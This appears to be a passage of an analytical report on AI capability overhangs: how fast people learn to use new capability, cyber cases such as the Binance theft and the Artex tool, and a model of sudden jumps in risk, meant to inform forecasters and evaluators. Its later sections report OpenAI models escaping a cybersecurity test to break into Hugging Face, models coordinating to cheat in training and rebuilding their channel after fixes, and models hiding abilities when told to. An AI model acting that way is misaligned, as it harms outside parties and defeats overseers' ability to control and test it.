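In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This describes the hackers' general habits and does not establish that the Binance thieves used AI.

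*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes Binance's investigation, which traced the attack back to June. An engineer who wanted a popular AI programming tool had downloaded malicious software. The hackers also held fake job interviews and took control of some of the company's internal AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that these internal tools were the only new element and that the hackers needed no AI for the other steps.

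Segal's explanation fits the published evidence better. The hackers may well have used AI to write messages or choose victims, but nobody has shown that the theft depended on it. Binance says it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year, which suggests a patient, well-staffed organization. Such a group probably gains less from a tool like Artex than an amateur does. The case also shows that a company can give attackers new opportunities by adopting AI tools before it learns to secure those tools.

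People can also easily blame AI for unrelated failures. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks around the time of the FBI's alert about Artex. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence had emerged linking the outages to the tool.

### Why defenders take longer

Defenders can use the same models, which have become very good at finding flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

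Repairs often lag behind the discovery of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these were marked as fixed, although some reports were probably recent and some repairs may not have reached the list.

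An attacker needs only one flaw that works, but a defender has to get repairs installed everywhere. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, roughly that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. If a defender's AI agent crashes a server, it may stop a hospital from working, whereas an attacker usually loses very little from the same mistake.

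Defenders do have one advantage in that developers can give them a new model before attackers get anything comparable. Danzig calls the advantage of moving first in cybersecurity significant but perishable. How long it lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best ones. The AI Security Institute put that gap at 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests and found a smaller gap in tests of models up to early 2026.

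Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do. A company that finds and repairs the relevant flaws in four months will finish before the attackers have the model, but one that needs nine months will be exposed for three. Attackers may not have to wait the full six months, since they can buy illegal access or try to get around a commercial model's safeguards. By late 2025 the institute had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested.

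### Which groups should have short delays

Fraudsters, extortion gangs and other criminals who attack many targets online should have the shortest delays. Their attempts are cheap, they see the results quickly, and a ready-made tool can supply most of the skill they lack. Artex suggests that the fastest need only weeks once such a tool exists. State hacking groups can probably adopt AI just as quickly and don't have to wait for others to build the tool, but they were already good at breaking into systems.

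A group that must build something physical in secret, with few chances to test it, will probably take much longer. How well it learns may then matter more than what it owns. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005), which presents a study of five groups including Aum, argues that authorities can judge threats more accurately if they understand how well a group learns. A group that keeps to one project and takes its failed tests seriously would be more worrying than a richer one that behaves like Aum.

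The evidence about hackers comes only from attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC says that present AI tools are noisy, and so easy to detect, but that later ones may be stealthier. If hackers carried out 100 noisy attacks and 100 quiet ones, and investigators detected 80 of the noisy ones but only 10 of the quiet ones, they might conclude that quiet attacks are rare. The most skilled users of AI could be missing from the record, in which case the first effective use came earlier than anyone has documented.

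The typical attacker also looks faster than they are, because gangs that tried an AI tool and gave up leave little trace. The weeks it took the first users of Artex are therefore not comparable with the average lags that Hariri and Wingender calculated for whole groups of states. Police could improve the comparison by checking computers seized in ordinary cybercrime cases for AI tools, including tools the owners never used successfully.

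## When can unused capability turn into a sudden jump in risk?

The delay between AI gaining a capability and users learning to use it gives everybody else time to prepare. If the delay shrinks, some of that time disappears, and deployed capability can rise much faster than the AI models improve. A simple mathematical model illustrates how large such a jump could be, but it is not a forecast because nobody has measured the delay well enough.

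### A model of the lag

Let *C*(*t*) be what the best available AI can do at time *t*, and suppose it grows exponentially at rate *g*. Suppose also that users get from AI what the best model could do *L* months earlier. Deployed capability *U* is then

*U*(*t*) = *C*(*t* − *L*(*t*)).

Taking logarithms gives ln *U*(*t*) = ln *C*(0) + *g*(*t* − *L*(*t*)), so deployed capability grows at the rate

*g*(1 − d*L*/d*t*),

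where d*L*/d*t* is the change in the lag per month.

A steady lag postpones risk without reducing it, because deployed capability still grows as fast as the best models improve. If the lag grows by half a month every month, deployed capability grows at half that speed. Anyone who watches only the users will then see slow progress and miss the growing unused capability. If the lag shrinks, deployed capability grows faster than the models improve.

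*C* is usually measured by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, such as 50%. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that the horizon for software tasks doubled about once every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

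Suppose users are 24 months behind the best model and cut that lag to 6 months over half a year. By the end, they can do what the best model could do at the start, so they have covered 24 months of progress in six. If capability doubles every seven months, their deployed capability has grown by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 10.8. With a constant lag, it would have grown by a factor of only 2^(6/7), or about 1.8. Because the lag shrinks by three months per month, users cover four months of progress each month instead of one.

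Models have since begun to improve faster. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the time horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months before making that estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. It calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. The table repeats the example with these figures.

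| Doubling time | Lag stays at 24 months | Lag falls from 24 months to 6 | Lag falls from 24 months to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 | 10.8 | 19.5 |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 | 34.4 | 83.5 |
| 4.2 months | 2.7 | 52.5 | 141 |

The results are very sensitive to the doubling time. A 10% error in the 4.2-month figure would change 52.5 to as little as 37 or as much as 82. Most of the growth in these calculations has already happened by the time the lag starts to shrink, so the size of a jump depends mainly on how fast models improved over the past two years, which researchers can measure, and less on how fast they will improve next.

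The last column gives the largest possible jump. Users cannot get more out of AI than the best model can do, so the lag cannot fall below zero. In half a year, deployed capability can grow by at most the overhang at the start multiplied by six months of new progress. Once the lag reaches zero, deployed capability can grow only as fast as the models improve.

A pause in building better models would not immediately stop risk from rising. If *C* stopped growing today and users kept adopting capabilities 24 months after they appeared, deployed capability would keep rising for another 24 months. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, it would grow about fiftyfold in that period.

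Researchers have measured one real lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best models at hacking, and it is shrinking slowly. The AI Security Institute put it at 4 to 7 months in its 2026 tests, down from between 6 and 10 months. The midpoint fell by about two and a half months in roughly a year. In the model, this makes the hacking ability of people who rely on open-weight models grow about 20% faster than that of the best models, which is a noticeable acceleration but far from a sudden jump.

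### Thresholds and crowds

A rise in capability matters most when it lets somebody do harm that they could not do before. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular person or group becomes able to cause a particular harm. The ladder is everything they can use to reach it, such as money, skill, equipment and AI. A state laboratory may already be much closer to the gate than a novice is, so the same model can make the harm possible for the laboratory but not for the novice.

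Suppose an attack requires AI that can handle eight-hour tasks, and attackers can currently get it to handle one-hour tasks, so they need three more doublings. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every 4.2 months and attackers' lag in using it stays constant, defenders have almost 13 months to prepare. If the lag shrinks by three months every month, defenders have just over three months. Even a fiftyfold jump in the length of task attackers can get AI to handle may do no harm if it still falls short of what an attack requires.

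Sometimes AI cannot supply all the skills a person lacks. CSIS describes one study in which people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol if they used a leading AI model than if they had only the internet. But in a separate trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people could complete the laboratory work. People who cannot carry out a protocol gain little from being able to write one sooner.

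The number of groups that catch up at once also matters. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups could each become dangerous with the right tool. If they learn separately over five years, about 17 more become dangerous each month, and the police can hire and train as the problem grows. The average lag falls smoothly, even though each group makes its own sudden jump. If one free tool makes all of them dangerous within a month, the total is the same but nobody has had time to respond. A sudden jump across a whole society needs a common cause, such as the release of that tool.

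### What could shrink the lag

New tools are the most obvious common cause. Percy Scott's gears let any gun pointer do what one gifted sailor had done by instinct, and a program can spread an expert's method much more cheaply. Artex did this for hackers within weeks in 2026. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, points out that a company can keep its best model to itself, but anybody can copy a good scaffold once people know how to build it.

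Public demonstrations can end doubts about whether something is possible, as Prussia's victories did for the breech-loading rifle. In spring 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete an attack on a second network. Around the same time, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI to find security flaws. Attackers can read such results too, but they still need a tool and access to a model, so a demonstration alone probably shortens the lag less than one released with code.

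A crisis can remove people and rules that keep an organization from using what it already has, as the Battle of the Somme did when it led to Falkenhayn's dismissal. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. An earlier, smaller scare had changed much less. According to one timeline that CSIS describes, OpenAI found weeks before the attack that models in training were using shared computers to coordinate their cheating. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, and the models rebuilt their communication channel within days.

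Rivalry also leads to earlier adoption, as it seems to have done for states whose neighbors bought a new weapon. Osborne appeals to the fear of falling behind to urge governments to adopt AI. He writes that among the more than 70 countries where people use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much of its "thinking capabilities" per person as others, and he warns that those behind may find it hard to catch up. The Pentagon's order to adopt leading models within 30 days of release is a better example because it came from a government rather than a company with a product to sell.

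Rivalry between AI companies may have the opposite effect, because they hurry to build the next model before anybody has finished learning to use the last. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that slowing down would therefore help the leading laboratories by giving them time to reduce the overhangs their own progress has created.

AI agents could shorten the lag by doing some of the adoption work themselves. The nearest historical parallel is the American steel companies that hired experienced British workers to run the Bessemer process. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 to rebuild the writer Umberto Eco's library as a 3D model. The agent could not find a floor plan, so it chose to work from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogs. It read the spines frame by frame and placed about 5,000 books. A few years earlier, a user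 would have had to invent that method and connect the tools. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

The Hugging Face break-in went further because nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company, so the attack did not have to wait for users to learn what the agents could do. In ordinary organizations, though, agents mainly speed up discovering uses and building tools. They do little to speed up decisions about what is permitted and who is responsible.

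A new tool seems the most likely cause of a sudden jump in risk over the next year or two, because it can reach thousands of people who already have access to a model and need little reorganization to use it. Agents could have a larger effect later if organizations let them redesign the work as well as do it.

### How much can better elicitation add?

A jump in risk can be large only if there is a lot of unused capability. The best evidence on how much there is comes from attempts to improve existing models. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues found that tools, better prompts and further training could cheaply raise a model's performance. In the most striking case that Goemans and colleagues cite from this work, specialized data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more computing power for training would have.

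That finding is now out of date, because developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, mainly by training them to reason step by step and to use tools. In the AI Security Institute's comparison on a programming test, the advantage from the best scaffolding peaked in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The institute could not tell why the advantage then shrank. Scaffolding may matter less for newer models, or the models may have nearly run out of problems to solve on that test. The people who build scaffolds may also have fallen behind the models, which would be another example of a lag.

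Models still perform much better when they can use more computing power during a task, and newer models gain the most. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard hacking tests so that it can compare results over time. When it removes the limit, the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

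Small models can also catch up with larger ones by combining many attempts. Goemans and colleagues describe a method that let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, match OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, likewise criticize reporting one model's accuracy on a single run. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success here, as they do for attackers, but only when somebody can recognize the right answer. It is easy to tell whether a break-in worked and hard to tell whether a business plan is good.

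More training after a model's first release can also contribute to a sudden jump in risk. The version of Mythos Preview that beat both of AISI's networks was a later version of a model the institute had already tested. A judgment based on the earlier version would have been out of date within weeks or months, even though the model's name was the same.

In December 2025, Import AI (2025) described a "cyber-AI capability overhang", and these results support that description. But much of the gain costs money. If a task needs 40 times as many tokens, most users may know how to do it but decide not to pay. That part of the overhang will shrink as prices fall, even if users learn nothing new.

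### Is the overhang dangerous?

AI safety researchers disagree, mostly in online posts, about whether unused capability is dangerous. Those who think it is argue that people spend too little time on each model before the next one replaces it. They say researchers last explored models thoroughly in the years around 2018, when thousands worked with the same few systems.

Nobody can put a firm upper limit on what existing models could do. Most experts would probably reject the claim that a strong team with four years and plenty of computing power could use today's models to automate 95% of AI research, but no one has run an experiment that could refute it. This matters because developers' safety plans usually require stronger protections once a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If the test misses much of what the model can do, the model may be well past the threshold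 by the time those protections are required. If the developer has already released the model's weights, it cannot take the model back.

The skeptics reply that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at huge numbers of tasks, has already drawn out much of the easy capability. They accept that models may still have room to improve at messy work, but argue that a model's performance on tasks it trained for roughly indicates the most that better elicitation could achieve elsewhere. They also say that months of work on scaffolding have often gained less than waiting half a year for the next model. One of them guesses that spending vastly more on computing would gain as much as 6 to 12 months of ordinary progress.

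In the model, a lead of 6 to 12 months corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 to 7 if the doubling time is 4.2 months. So even under the skeptical estimate, a jump could be large enough to matter to somebody just below a threshold. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the overhang is growing and whether anybody could exploit it with few resources, and less about whether it exists.

The skeptics are probably right about programming and similar work, where developers train hardest and scaffolding now adds less than it did. Their rough upper limit is less reassuring for other work because it assumes that skill at one kind of task indicates potential at another, and that the model is performing as well as it can. The AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes hide their abilities in a test when told to, though by late 2025 it had no evidence of models doing so on their own.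 Reasoning models were also the kind of surprise the worried side has in mind, since earlier models had gained little from more time to think.

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by testing old models. They could give the best model from 18 months ago today's tools and a generous budget, then measure how much of the progress since then it can reproduce. If it can reproduce most of that progress, there was a large overhang 18 months ago and there is probably one now. If it can't, the progress came mainly from better models.

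### Where the model breaks down

The model treats capability as a single number, but an AI system's score depends heavily on the kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If slow learning caused this gap, OpenAI's researchers would be about 21 months behind their own models, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings of 4.2 months each. That seems unlikely, since they were using agents all day. The gap more likely exists because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. METR warns that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and that agents do worse on messier work. A forecaster who uses a benchmark score as *C* in the formula will therefore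 overestimate both the overhang and the possible jump.

A tenfold increase in an AI model's time horizon can be a small step or a large one, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than their length at any given time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but one plausible error shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, a model could therefore cross a given threshold about five months earlier or later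 than estimated. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The formula also assumes that *C* grows regardless of what users do. In an AI laboratory, the users build the next model, so a shorter lag there can raise *g*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If so, the overhang no longer sets a fixed limit on the jump, because using it up helps create more capability.

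Finally, deployed capability is not the same as risk. If attackers lag by *L*ₐ months, defenders by *L*_d, and capability doubles every *D* months, attackers have an advantage of

2^((*L*_d − *L*ₐ)/*D*).

If attackers lag by 6 months, defenders lag by 12, and capability doubles every 4.7 months, the attackers' advantage is about 2.4. A tool that halved only the attackers' lag would raise it to 3.8. A tool that halved both lags would lower it to 1.6, even though attacks would become more sophisticated. Attack and defense do not really share one scale, but the direction of these changes is still informative. A sudden fall in the lag is most dangerous when it happens for attackers first.

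### Rules for forecasters and evaluators

Forecasters should predict capability separately from the lag before organizations use it. Benchmarks and computing budgets help predict capability, while new tools, lifted restrictions and changes in working methods help predict the lag. Both forecasts need frequent revision. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

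Reporting separate scenarios is also better than reporting an average. If there is an 80% chance that deployed capability grows 1.8-fold in half a year and a 20% chance that it grows 10.8-fold, the average is 3.6-fold, which matches neither scenario. A defender who prepares for 3.6-fold growth will be unready for 10.8-fold growth.

Evaluators should elicit as much capability from models as they can, including by training them further for the task and testing them at several budgets. METR usually spends a short period on elicitation using a few practice tasks, and its whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. A determined user has months. Since no tester can try everything, Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a particular actor could get from the model with given resources in a given time. A result for a small gang with $10,000 and three months, for example, is more useful than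 a single score. It also shows which drop in price or new tool would change the answer.

Leading users, such as OpenAI's researchers, give early warning of what others will do later. Forecasters should ask what these users achieve and whether a cheaper tool could let everyone else do the same. If the leaders succeed mainly because they have very large budgets, others will follow when prices fall. If the leaders also struggle, AI probably can't do the task well yet, and ordinary users are missing less than the benchmarks suggest.

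Old models need retesting whenever a better scaffold or training method appears. CSIS recommends reassessing models after material changes in performance. Retesting matters most for open-weight models because people can keep using them indefinitely. If a model scored 20% at release and scores 45% with tools built a year later, the first test missed at least 25 percentage points of what the model could do. Testers who record such gaps can estimate how much their tests of the newest models are missing.
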